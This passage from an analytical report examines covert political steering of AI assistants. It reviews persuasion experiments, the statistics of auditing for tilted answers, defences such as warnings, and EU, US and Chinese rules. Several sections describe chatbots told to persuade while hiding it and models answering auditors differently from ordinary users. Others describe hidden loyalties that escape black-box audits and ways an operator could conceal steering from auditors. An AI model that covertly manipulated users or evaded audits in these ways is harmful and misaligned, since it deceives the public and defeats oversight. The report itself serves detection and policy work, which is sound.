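In the second experiment, the researchers recorded participants' opinions weeks in advance and covered four topics, including the death penalty and fracking. Opinions again moved towards the model's side, while the control group's did not. About three-quarters of those who received biased suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Most also denied that the assistant had influenced them. Neither experiment tested whether the effect lasted.

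### Slanted chatbots in political tasks

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, gave each of 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats in the United States a version of GPT-3.5 with a liberal slant, a conservative slant or no added slant. They produced the slant by adding hidden text before each user message. Participants knew they would be using AI, but the researchers did not mention bias.

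In one task, participants used the chatbot to learn about two obscure subjects, such as the Lacey Act of 1900, an American wildlife law, and covenant marriage, which is harder to end than an ordinary marriage. They mostly treated the chatbot like a search engine, and 80.7% of their opening questions just asked what the subject was. This is much closer to how people ordinarily use an assistant than a debate with a chatbot about a set position.

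Compared with Democrats who used the neutral chatbot, those who used the conservative one moved to the right on subjects that conservatives tend to support, and those who used the liberal one moved to the left. The conservative chatbot's coefficient in a logistic regression was 0.98, so the odds of a larger shift to the right were about 2.7 times (e^0.98) as high as with the neutral chatbot. Republicans moved to the left after using the liberal chatbot.

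On subjects that liberals tend to support, the conservative chatbot reduced support in both parties, but the liberal one had no more effect than the neutral one, which itself moved people to the left. A campaign might therefore gain very little by tilting an assistant towards a position the assistant already favoured.

In the other task, participants acted as a city's mayor and divided money between public safety, education, veterans and welfare. The chatbot commented on their proposed budget, and they could discuss it before making a final decision. Democrats who used the conservative chatbot cut education's share of the budget by an average of 5.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.4 to 9.0) and raised the share for veterans by 5.5 points (3.0 to 8.0). Republicans who used the liberal chatbot cut public safety by 6.6 points (3.9 to 9.3) and raised education by 5.0 points (2.6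 to 7.4). The slanted chatbots used similar persuasive techniques to the neutral one, but emphasised different concerns, such as security or fairness.

Afterwards, 54% of the people who had used a slanted chatbot correctly said that it was biased. They seemed to be swayed as much as those who had not noticed, but the study was too small to rule out a difference, and the researchers did not control who noticed. A more recent experiment, *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, randomly varied how biased ChatGPT seemed to participants and found that it was less persuasive when it seemed biased. A slant that half of users can spot therefore probably makes a chatbot less persuasive, even though Fisher and colleagues did not detect this effect.

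In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) chose a more familiar subject, American defence spending. The 336 participants rated their preferred level of spending from 1 to 8, exchanged at least six messages with a chatbot, and rated it again. The researchers told one chatbot to argue subtly for higher spending, one to argue for lower spending, and one to stay balanced. All three used accurate facts.

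| Chatbot | Average change in preferred spending |
|---|---|
| Argued for an increase | +0.18 |
| Neutral | −0.25 |
| Argued for a decrease | −0.44 |

People who used the chatbot that favoured an increase ended up 0.43 points higher than those who used the neutral one, equivalent to about 6 points on a 0–100 scale. The chatbot that favoured a decrease did not differ significantly from the neutral one. Another 178 people started the study but did not finish it or did not exchange enough messages. If people who disliked a slanted chatbot were more likely to leave, the results would exaggerate its effect.

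Wise and colleagues also report that a chatbot with values that don't match its user's could backfire, but their figures offer little support for this. Of the 35 conservatives who used the chatbot that favoured cuts, 12 ended up wanting higher spending, compared with nine of the 35 who used the neutral one. Liberals whose chatbot favoured an increase were much more likely to move towards its position (37%) than away from it (11%). The researchers did not point out the framing to participants, and their analysis concentrates on spending preferences rather than on whether anybody noticed it.

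### Sponsored books

The best evidence on whether an assistant can hide a slant comes from a shopping experiment. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 American e-book readers choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. The researchers randomly marked one book in five as "sponsored" and did not tell most participants. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others a chatbot built on one of five leading models. Afterwards, participants said whether the system had favoured any books and, if so, which ones.

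| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Correctly identified promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that ranked sponsored books higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

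The last column shows the average share of the books each participant named as promoted that were actually promoted, with participants who noticed no promotion scored as zero. By chance, participants would have chosen a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Putting sponsored books first in a chat hardly changed that rate, so the conversation itself had little effect until the model was instructed to persuade.

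Hiding the persuasion made it much less effective. Compared with the chatbot that listed sponsored books first, the unrestrained persuader raised the share of people who chose a sponsored book by 34.4 percentage points. The concealed persuader raised it by 13.8, about 40% as much. But fewer of its users reported noticing any bias, 14.6% compared with 22.3% for the unrestrained version.

The models often promoted sponsored books by underselling the alternatives. They wrote longer descriptions of sponsored books and attached more caveats to the others. Unfavourable caveats about the other books were most strongly associated with the choice of a sponsored book, followed by flat descriptions of the other books. The models chose their own tactics, so Salvi and colleagues cannot be sure that these tactics caused the choices. But an assistant could use the same tactics when describing politicians.

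Participants could later exchange their book for a dollar. About a third kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as evidence that the chatbots had genuinely convinced people. It may also mean that most participants did not care much which book they got, since about two-thirds preferred the dollar, whereas most people care more about political issues such as taxes or a war. When the researchers revealed the manipulation, the share who kept their book fell by only about 5 points among those who had used a persuasive chatbot.

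### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

In all of these experiments, researchers chose the subject, whereas a real assistant has to wait for its users to raise one. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment in which the assistant also had to wait, which makes it the closest test so far of what a steered assistant would do. The experiment was preregistered, and the paper was published in late November 2026.

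Researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups and gave them a custom-built chatbot. In the first group, the chatbot argued against the user's existing view on an economic policy, but only when the topic came up naturally, and it did not reveal that it was trying to persuade. The second group used an unmodified version of the chatbot. The third group also used the unmodified version, then had a single conversation in which the AI argued openly.

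After eight weeks, the hidden persuasion had shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation had shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 percentage points.

In the open conversation, AI changed participants' minds about the policy, and the effect was as large as Chen, Kalla and Le had found in their survey experiments on tuition fees and the minimum wage. The covert effect therefore cannot have been small merely because the participants were hard to persuade or the policy was a poor choice.

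Velez and colleagues compared their covert chatbot with an ordinary one that people could use for just as long. Comparing it with no chatbot could make the effect of an assistant's ordinary answers look like steering, since Fisher and colleagues' neutral model changed opinions by itself.

The abstract does not give confidence intervals, how often the policy came up, or whether users noticed. By a rough calculation, equal groups would have had about 1,050 people each, and a simple comparison between two of them would have a margin of error of about ±0.085 standard deviations. The true covert effect could then be zero, or as large as 0.12, which is still only a third of the open effect. The researchers probably got a more precise estimate by adjusting for participants' earlier answers.

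### One point and 21 points

A standardised effect is the average shift divided by the spread of people's answers:

standardised effect = difference between group averages ÷ standard deviation of the answers

On this scale, the open conversation was about 11 times as effective as eight weeks of hidden persuasion in the same experiment. Measured in percentage points, it was 21 times as effective.

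The standardised scale measures every shift, whereas the yes-or-no question counts only people who change sides, so the yes-or-no result depends on how many began close to the dividing line. Rounding also matters when an effect is this small. A reported 1 point could be anything from 0.5 to 1.5, so the ratio could be between about 14 and 43.

Neither reason accounts for the whole difference. If opinions followed a bell curve with the dividing line in the middle, a shift of 0.034 standard deviations would move 1.4% of people across the line, and a shift of 0.36 would move 14%. The open conversation moved 21%. Many participants may have started near the line, or the AI may have argued about the exact issue in the yes-or-no question. The percentage-point figure is more useful to a campaign that needs votes, though it concerns a policy rather than a candidate.

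### How often the subject comes up

Rare exposure is probably the main reason why the field experiment found much smaller effects than the short tasks. Fisher and colleagues required at least three messages on the assigned subject, and Wise and colleagues required six. Participants in Salvi and colleagues' study had to ask about books to finish.

People seldom use assistants for politics. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* that 84.4% of 625 active ChatGPT users said they used it most often for productivity. Questions about any single economic policy would make up a tiny part of the rest.

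Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, distinguish between receiving a message and accepting it, an idea they take from the political scientist John Zaller. Applied to a steered assistant, this gives:

average effect = share of users who raise the subject × average effect on those users

If a covert conversation was as persuasive as the open one, the average effect of 0.034 would mean that about 9% of participants brought up the policy (0.034 ÷ 0.36). If concealment left only 40% of the effect, as it did with the books, the share would be about 24%. Both figures are plausible. The abstract does not give the actual share, so it is not yet clear how much of the small average effect was due to rare exposure and how much to weak persuasion.

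Timing may have widened the gap between the two methods, because the open conversation came at the end of the experiment, while some of the covert arguments could have been weeks old when the researchers measured opinions. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, more than half of a conversation's effect had disappeared after a month, so a survey taken some weeks after the open conversation would probably have found a smaller difference.

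Frequent exposure to a biased AI can make a person's own bias build up. In one part of Glickman and Sharot's *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024), 50 people judged whether faces looked sad or happy while seeing the answers of a biased AI, which they believed was another person. Their share of "sad" answers rose from 50.5% in the first set of trials to 55.3% in the last. But they made the same kind of judgement repeatedly in one session, and an assistant has much less opportunity to influence a user who asks about a tax once in October and again in November.

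### How strong the slant was

A second explanation is that the covert chatbot was less persuasive even when people discussed politics with it. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) supports this, because its participants did talk to the models about politics. Models instructed to argue for a side changed people's opinions, but models that just provided information, with whatever political lean they already had, did not. The estimate for the informational conversations was precise enough to rule out even the smallest effect the researchers had decided beforehand would matter.

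Deliberate covert steering should be somewhat stronger than a model's ordinary lean, but the result suggests that a very mild slant has no effect even on an attentive audience. Fisher and colleagues used a much stronger slant, with separate instructions for each subject, but half of their participants recognised it, so a campaign could not safely use it.

Secrecy itself doesn't seem to make an AI much more persuasive. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conversations about conspiracy theories, telling people that the AI was meant to change their minds did not detectably weaken its effect. If disclosure makes so little difference, a covertly steered assistant gives up forceful argument and may gain little in return, apart from a lower risk of exposure.

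### Unfamiliar subjects, choices and other issues

How firmly participants already held their opinions may explain some of the difference in results between experiments. Few people have a view on the Lacey Act, and the participants whom Costello and colleagues moved in both directions were unsure about the conspiracy theory. By contrast, Velez and colleagues' chatbot always argued against a view that the user already held.

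But the experiments do not divide neatly by how familiar their subjects were. People know roughly what schools and the police do, and Fisher and colleagues' chatbots still changed their budgets. Defence spending is familiar too. Settled opinions alone cannot explain the gap between the two methods in the field experiment, because the open conversation changed people's minds about the same policy. They could still matter if changing a settled opinion takes a sustained argument, while a few slanted sentences are enough to form a new one. Nobody has tested this by running the same covert chatbot for weeks on one familiar and one obscure subject.

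Choices may also be easier to change than attitudes. A person who has to pick a book or finish a budget needs an answer, and often has no strong reason to reject the one the chatbot gives. In the budget task, 48% of participants asked the chatbot for its opinion, compared with about 6% in the task about obscure subjects.

Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026), in *What Would Jeeves Do?*, found a similar difference with an AI that had no hidden aim. They surveyed about 4,000 Americans and had some of them talk with the AI for up to five minutes about inflation and their finances. The AI generally advised people to spend less, and its advice changed how their expectations affected planned and actual spending. But the conversation left their explanations of inflation and understanding of economics largely unchanged.

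A campaign might therefore do better by influencing a decision that someone brings to an assistant than by trying to change their politics. A voter who asks how to vote on an unfamiliar local ballot measure is much like someone choosing a book. The comparison is only suggestive, because none of these experiments measured a real vote, and the voter may have strong feelings about the parties behind each side.

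The field experiment also tilted answers about only one policy. An assistant's owner could reach more users by tilting answers about many subjects, as the changes to Grok in 2025 did. Even a campaign with a single aim could cover several related subjects. To weaken support for Ukraine, for example, an assistant could slant its answers about corruption, energy prices, refugees and the latest battle. More users would see slanted answers, and some would see them repeatedly. However, each answer would address the campaign's aim only indirectly, and there would be more slanted answers for an auditor to find.

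A steered assistant could also influence people by helping them write. Someone who asks it to draft a letter about a new tax might adopt its arguments, as Williams-Ceci and colleagues' participants did. This too depends on people choosing to write about the subject.

### What the small effect leaves open

Shortly before Velez and colleagues published their results, Tadepalli (2026) argued in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that there was no evidence of real-world AI persuasion to match the large effects found in studies. The field experiment suggests that this is because an assistant cannot make its users sit through an argument. Velez and colleagues therefore conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies.

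This conclusion is well supported for a familiar policy and a general audience, but less so for breaking news. On the day a rumour appears, thousands of people may ask an assistant about it, and many will not yet have an opinion. They are also asking about a fact, such as whether a candidate committed a crime, so a false answer might mislead them without any further argument. Microsoft's and Google's assistants repeated the Talarico story in these conditions, but nobody measured the effect on the people who asked.

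It is also unclear how much covert steering would move undecided voters. Velez and colleagues' chatbot argued against each user's opinion, whereas a campaign would push everyone in the same direction. Users who already agreed with the campaign could not move much further, while those with no firm view might move more than the average participant did. The overall effect could be larger or smaller than 1 percentage point, depending on how many people were undecided and whether they asked the assistant about the topic.

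A very small effect could matter across a large population. Mor Naaman, who worked on the writing experiments, told Science News that 20,000 people in Pennsylvania would be enough to change the outcome of an election. A shift of 1 percentage point among two million users would be that many people. But this calculation treats an opinion about an economic policy as a vote, and it assumes that the 1-point effect is not due to chance. An experiment would need far more than 3,160 people to establish an effect that small, so a campaign that achieved it would find it very hard to tell.

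## Whether covert steering would be discovered and stopped

A steered assistant is of little use to a campaign if someone discovers it within days. In the field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by about 1 percentage point. To move opinion further, a campaign would have to run longer or slant the assistant's answers more, and either would raise the risk of discovery. Users, outside auditors, the company's own staff and governments might all notice the steering, though none of them sees everything the assistant does.

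### What users notice

Users see only their own conversations, so someone who gets a slanted answer about a treaty cannot tell whether other people got the same one. Comparing answers with a friend may not help, because the same question can get different answers by chance. In 2025, users caught the crudest changes to Grok within hours, largely because Grok also replies in public.

Most people miss a concealed slant in private chats. In the book-buying experiment by Salvi and colleagues, only about one person in seven noticed the concealed promotion, but 68% of the books those people named as promoted really were. Noticing that something is being promoted is therefore harder than identifying what it is.

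Political slants may be easier to recognise, because many people know what left-wing and right-wing arguments sound like. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) tested chatbots with a deliberate left or right lean, and most participants identified the lean correctly. Given a choice, 88.8% of liberals picked the left-leaning chatbot and 64.2% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. Users may therefore complain little about a slant they agree with, but it would also change few of their minds. A slant on a subject with no obvious party line, such as a foreign election, would be harder to recognise.

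### How many answers an auditor needs

An auditor can ask the same questions thousands of times and count the results. Suppose half of an assistant's answers on a subject favour one side, and a hidden instruction raises that share to 52%. Only one answer in 50 changes, which no individual user could detect. An auditor who saved answers from before the change can compare the two shares, and needs roughly this many answers in each set:

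n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares before and after. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the auditor an 80% chance of detecting a real tilt. For a change from 50% to 52%, n is about 9,800, or 19,600 answers in total. Larger tilts need far fewer:

| Change in the share favouring one side | Answers needed in each set |
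|---|---|
| 50% to 52% | 9,800 |
| 50% to 55% | 1,560 |
| 50% to 60% | 384 |
| 50% to 70% | 90 |

A person or another model also has to judge which side each answer favours. If the judge gets one answer in ten wrong at random, a 2-point tilt looks like 1.6 points, so the auditor needs about 15,300 answers in each set instead of 9,800.

A program can ask 20,000 questions fairly cheaply, so an auditor who knows which subject to test can find even a small tilt. A narrow tilt is harder to find because the auditor usually doesn't know the subject. Suppose an operator tilts answers by 20 points on one subject in 100. If the auditor spreads questions evenly over all 100 subjects and averages the results, the shift is only 0.2 points, and detecting it takes about 980,000 answers in each of the two sets being compared.

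Testing each subject separately is much more efficient, but with a 5% risk of a false alarm on each test, about five of the 100 subjects will look tilted by chance. Keeping the risk at 5% for the whole audit requires a stricter threshold, which raises the number of answers from 90 to about 215 per subject in each set, or 43,000 altogether. If the tilt is also limited to one of ten languages and one of five groups of users, the auditor must check 5,000 combinations and needs more than three million answers.

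A sensible auditor would start with elections, wars and the assistant owner's known interests, and might find the tilt much sooner. But the calculation assumes that somebody saved answers from before the tilt began. Without those answers, an auditor can only compare one assistant with another, and assistants differ for many reasons unrelated to steering. Ordinary updates also change answers, so even a clear shift does not prove that anyone intended it.

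*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* describes a test that works without earlier answers. A judge model reads two answers to the same kind of request, one on a left-wing topic and one on a right-wing topic. It scores the difference in treatment as 0 for none, 1 for slight and 2 for clear, and records which side benefits. This works for American party politics, but a pipeline dispute or a border war has no obvious counterpart to compare it with.

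### Answers that depend on who is asking

Auditors may also get different answers than ordinary users do. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, collected 30,990 responses from six leading models to standard political questionnaires, changing only what the asker said about themselves. On the 500 questions that most divide Americans by party, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats than of Republicans 70–77% of the time. When the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, this share fell by 28 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model. When the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat, it rose to 85–93%.

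When the asker claimed to be a university researcher auditing AI, the results stayed within five points of those when the asker gave no identity. The models seem to treat a questionnaire from an unidentified asker as a researcher's work anyway. When asked to describe the likely asker, they named a researcher, pollster or academic in 94% of 353 replies. Törnberg and Schimmel caution that models' reports about themselves may not reflect how they produce answers.

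There is no sign that anyone deliberately built these models to treat auditors differently, but an operator who wanted to hide steering could do so, for instance by steering answers only for established accounts on the consumer app. Many audits use the API, where results can already differ from those on the chat pages, as the Foundation for Defense of Democracies found with citations of the Pravda network. Auditors can use real accounts with varied histories instead, but this is slow and multiplies the number of answers they need to collect.

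### What the company can see

A company's staff can read the system prompt, the training data and records of who changed them, while users have to infer bias from the assistant's answers. Colleagues are therefore more likely than users to catch a rogue employee, provided they check. At xAI in February 2025 they evidently did not, since users found the unapproved instruction about Musk and Trump.

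Fine-tuning is harder to inspect than a prompt. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that testers who could only question a model mostly missed a narrow hidden loyalty, even when they knew whom it favoured. Checking the training data worked better. The developer normally holds that data, so an honest company is much better placed than an outsider to find what an employee or supplier has planted.

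Staff can also monitor the reasoning that some models write out before answering, but this fails if someone has told the model to hide its political identity, as in *Biases in the Blind Spot*.

Some companies test their models for political neutrality and publish the results. In November 2025, Anthropic released a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts that make the same request from opposing political positions. A month earlier, OpenAI had estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in ordinary use showed signs of political bias. That figure is low partly because most conversations have nothing to do with politics. Even at that rate, up to 1,000 of every ten million answers could be biased, so an assistant could still slant its answers on one seldom-discussed subject. These tests also concentrate on the American left and right, so an assistant could pass them while favouring one side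 in a foreign war.

Published system prompts let outsiders spot a suspicious sentence, but outsiders have to trust that the published text is the one in use, and it reveals nothing about fine-tuning. An owner who orders covert steering controls the tests, the published prompts and access to the training data. The remaining internal risk to the owner is that an employee will disclose the steering. Only one or two people might need to know about a prompt edit, whereas a fine-tuning run at a large company would probably involve more.

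### Warning users

If nobody can reliably find a tilt, companies or governments could try to make users more resistant to it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested two kinds of disclosure on 1,500 British adults in late July 2026. Each participant talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of "a campaign promoting this policy". The chatbot was identical for everyone, and only the information on the screen differed:

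| What participants saw | Average shift towards the policy, on a 0–100 scale |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 points |
| A label stating that the content was AI-generated | 13.1 points |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

The AI label made no difference, probably because 98–99% of participants in every group already knew they were talking to an AI. The fuller disclosure quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the order to conceal its goal, and roughly halved the chatbot's persuasive effect. People who saw it also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. Exposure may therefore reduce goodwill toward a campaign as well as its persuasive effect.

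A more general warning worked about as well. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand told some of 3,208 Americans that chatbots can be prompted to persuade and may emphasise one side of an issue. All the participants then talked to a model that tried to change their minds. Across two experiments, warnings reduced the change in opinion by 48.1% (95% confidence interval 36.8% to 59.5%), or about 2 points on a 0–100 scale. Telling people which way the model would argue added no significant protection. The warnings did not significantly reduce general trust in AI.

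*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings shown during the conversation. Its 488 participants asked for advice from a model with a harmful hidden aim. Some of them used an interface called DISARM, which marked manipulative passages, named the tactic and explained what hidden incentive it might serve. Beliefs in that group moved 78% less towards the model's aim. The design of a warning also matters, since most of the 12 people in an earlier trial ignored a detailed side panel but read short tags under the messages.

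These defences have a serious weakness if the operator is the one steering. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that a disclosure of purpose depends on what the operator reports and can mislead. A company that had secretly tilted its assistant would be unlikely to display the instruction it used, and might display a reassuring but incomplete one instead. If outsiders tilt the assistant by planting pages, an honest operator can't disclose the tilt because it doesn't know about it.

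A general warning does not depend on the operator's honesty, since a school or an election authority could give it. But the participants read the warning just before a single political conversation, and people who saw it every day might stop noticing it. An independent browser tool could flag pressure, as DISARM does. However, DISARM looks for tactics such as flattery and false scarcity, and a careful operator can slant political answers without them by leaving facts out. All three teams also used models that tried hard to persuade. Nobody has tested whether such defences work against a few slanted sentences in an otherwise useful answer.

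Suspicion of AI assistants can also do harm. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to talk 2,144 Americans out of economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, and was less persuasive when it seemed biased. A campaign that cannot steer an assistant could therefore still accuse it of bias and make its users less willing to accept corrections.

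### Defences against planted pages

An operator has more reason to cooperate against planted pages, because they damage its own product. It can exclude known propaganda sites from its search, label state-controlled sources, or warn users when the evidence on a subject is limited.

Exclusion lists have so far done little to improve the answers themselves, as GDI found when it tried one on Claude. Labels could help with state broadcasters, which supplied most of the hostile citations in the Latvian election audit, but not with a new site whose owner nobody has identified. Readers may also disregard the labels. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, a warning and "Sponsored" labels did not significantly reduce the share of people who chose a promoted book.

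Warnings about thin evidence look more promising, because the operator doesn't need to know who is behind a page. When GDI asked whether Russia had captured the village of Volnoye, Claude repeated the Russian defence ministry's claim but warned that it had found only Russian state media reports and no independent confirmation. Mistral included such a warning only some of the time. A campaign can try to defeat these warnings by spreading its claim across many seemingly unrelated sites. The warnings would also appear on true stories that only one local newspaper had covered.

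### China's trade in planted answers

In March 2026, Chinese state television's annual consumer-rights programme exposed firms that plant content for AI assistants, using the example of the wristband that did not exist. According to the *Hunan Daily*, a Communist Party newspaper, a reporter published only two articles generated by commercial software, and two hours later a model was recommending the wristband. Twelve hours after the broadcast revealed that the product was fake, some models were still recommending it.

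Exposure didn't end the business of steering AI assistants' answers. *Beijing Youth Daily*'s *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026) found in June that the publicity had made more people aware of it. Sellers had adopted blander names for the service, such as "source management", and judged their success by asking assistants the same questions before and after a campaign.

The industry then wrote its own rules. The *Securities Times* reported the first group standard, which is a standard issued by an industry body, for GEO services. *China Wrote The First GEO Rulebook After A TV Scandal* (Pentzek, 2026) explains that the new standards cover how firms measure a client's visibility in AI answers, their contracts and prices, and manipulation. They are voluntary. They may help an honest client avoid a dishonest supplier, but a covert political campaign has no reason to follow them.

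Assistants' own filters could matter more. On 17 October, DeepSeek opened its search service to other developers and said it would screen out GEO manipulation and low-quality AI-generated content. Xunkong (2026), in *留给GEO的时间不多了 AI推荐需更可信*, points out that announcing a filter does not mean it can recognise every manipulation. But people running a campaign that relies on gaps in a search system have to expect the operator to close some of them.

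### European and American law

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the techniques cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. Fines can reach 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Secret steering by an assistant's owner could well count as deceptive, but a regulator would have trouble proving material distortion and significant harm if the effect was a 1-point change in opinion. The ban probably does not cover someone who only publishes web pages, since that person neither supplies nor operates the assistant.

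Article 50 of the Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026, requires providers to tell people that they are dealing with an AI. Essentially the same disclosure made no difference in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. The EU's rules on political advertising, which require advertisers to name their sponsors, do not cover chatbots.

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, may be more useful to investigators. The European Commission's notice of 31 August 2026, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, classed ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine". The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA* (2026). *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's search function has 159.1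 million. The designation requires OpenAI to assess and reduce the risks that the service poses to society, submit to independent audits and give access to data. These duties do not yet bind the company, because the deadline is in January 2027, according to the law firm Slaughter and May.

Before the designation, Digital Watch's *EU considers classifying ChatGPT as a search engine under the DSA* reported that experts expected designation to move OpenAI from tests of its own design to binding, audited obligations. Data access could also reveal how often users ask about a subject, which outside auditors cannot see. But the duties apply to ChatGPT's search function, and it is unclear how far they cover slanted answers the model gives without searching. OpenAI will also choose and pay its own auditors, whose job is to check whether it has met its obligations rather than to look for a secret instruction.

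The United States has used its purchasing power instead. Under a July 2025 executive order, federal agencies may buy only language models that meet principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025, the White House budget office instructed agencies to write these principles into their contracts. The rules cover only what the government buys, so a company could supply a neutral version to agencies and a biased one to the public.

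### Who decides what is neutral

A state can steer assistants through neutrality rules themselves. The American order bans hidden bias, but it also singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as a destructive ideology, so suppliers can infer whose complaints to take seriously. A company that wants federal contracts might adjust its public models too, without anyone needing to issue a secret instruction.

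A government could also justify demanding changes by choosing which test to cite. All of the six models Törnberg and Schimmel tested leaned left when the asker gave no identity, but on the party-based questions all six moved to the right of centre when the asker was a conservative Republican. An official could cite the first result to demand a correction, even though the same models already give conservative users quite different answers. This is less of a problem with rules that require a company to show auditors its instructions and data, because the government doesn't have to define a neutral answer.

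China's approach shows how easily the two aims can merge. Its binding rules already require assistants to uphold "core socialist values". The *Hunan Daily* article that describes the fake wristband also proposes an alliance of Party media as part of a trustworthy information base for AI. Such an alliance might protect shoppers from invented products, but it would also give state media more influence over what assistants tell people about politics.

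## Reach and cost of the two methods

Popular assistants have far more users than any exposed propaganda campaign has had readers, but most of those users are not asking about politics. Propagandists have to find their smaller audience and often pay to reach it.

### Who asks assistants about politics

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, and Alphabet said in October that its Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users. The two figures can't meaningfully be added, because many people use both companies' products and a monthly count includes people who rarely open the app.

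*AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) summarises the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026*, which Simon co-wrote and which covers nine countries, including Britain, Japan and the United States. In the six countries with earlier data, 51% of people now use a standalone assistant every week, and 38% had used AI to get information in the previous week, up from 24% in 2025. Only 9% use it for news, though that is three times the 2024 share. People also see AI answers through search, where 57% had seen or used one in the previous week.

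Surveys of how many people use chatbots for news or politics give different figures depending on the question. Pew Research Center (2026) found in February that 13% of American adults got news from chatbots. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) reports that in October, just before the midterm elections, 8% said they were using chatbots for information about those elections. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports that 15% of registered voters planned to seek political information from chatbots, but the pollster recruited people through digital advertisements and text messages, which may have attracted heavier users of technology. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that 13% of eligible voters in Britain had used chatbots for political information around the 2024 general election.

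The broadest survey question gives the largest estimate of how many people use chatbots for political information. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), 56% of American adults said they never used chatbots to inform themselves about politics, so up to 44% do so at least occasionally. Seven months earlier, in Verasight's *Few Americans use large language models to get political information* (2025), 53% said they never did. The difference is within the margin of error, so there is no sign that political use grew.

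Simon reports that 72% of people who used AI for news trusted it, although people who distrust AI are presumably less likely to use it for news. Some people turn to AI when they have little other information. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘Who should I vote for?’* (2026) describes Mia Taylor, a Los Angeles County voter who faced dozens of local contests, photographed her ballot and asked Claude for help. However, 63% of Americans told Verasight they were not comfortable using a chatbot to choose a candidate.

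### The cost of writing propaganda

Generated propaganda has no ready-made audience, but it is cheap to write. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, assigned values to the cost formula that Goldstein and colleagues had used. Press reports suggested that Russian propaganda workers earned $1.41 to $9.53 and wrote 5 to 25 posts per hour. From these figures, Musser estimated that a human-written post cost $0.44 on average.

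A language model could save money even if only about a quarter of its drafts were usable. If three-quarters were usable, a campaign of ten million posts would save about $3 million, or two-thirds of its writing costs. Musser estimated from the size of the files Twitter released that Serbia and Saudi Arabia had each already posted about 17 million times.

AI companies could do little to make AI-generated propaganda more expensive. Musser estimates that even ideal monitoring of a commercial model would add less than $250,000 to the cost of ten million posts if propagandists could switch to a free model that was 90% as good.

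These figures are now mostly out of date, because most of the remaining cost was the time people spent reviewing drafts, and current models' drafts need less review. But better models can't save a campaign more than it would have spent on writers, about $4.4 million for ten million posts. Clock Tower X's latest agreement to work for Israel is worth slightly more than that every month. Musser adds that running fake accounts and finding ways to distribute posts may cost more than writing them.

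### The cost of persuading a voter

Chen and colleagues tried in 2025 to price the whole process, including the cost of getting people's attention. In one of their survey experiments, a three-minute video and a conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet both raised support for a tuition policy by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points remained a month later. The video and the chatbot were about equally persuasive once people were paying attention, so the comparison depended on what it cost to reach them:

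| How the campaign reaches people | Cost per view or conversation | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement that viewers cannot skip | $0.05 | 0.05 pp | $100 |
| Meta advertisement inviting people to chat | $3.68 | 5 pp | $74 |
| The same, with $1 for taking part | $2.64 | 5 pp | $53 |
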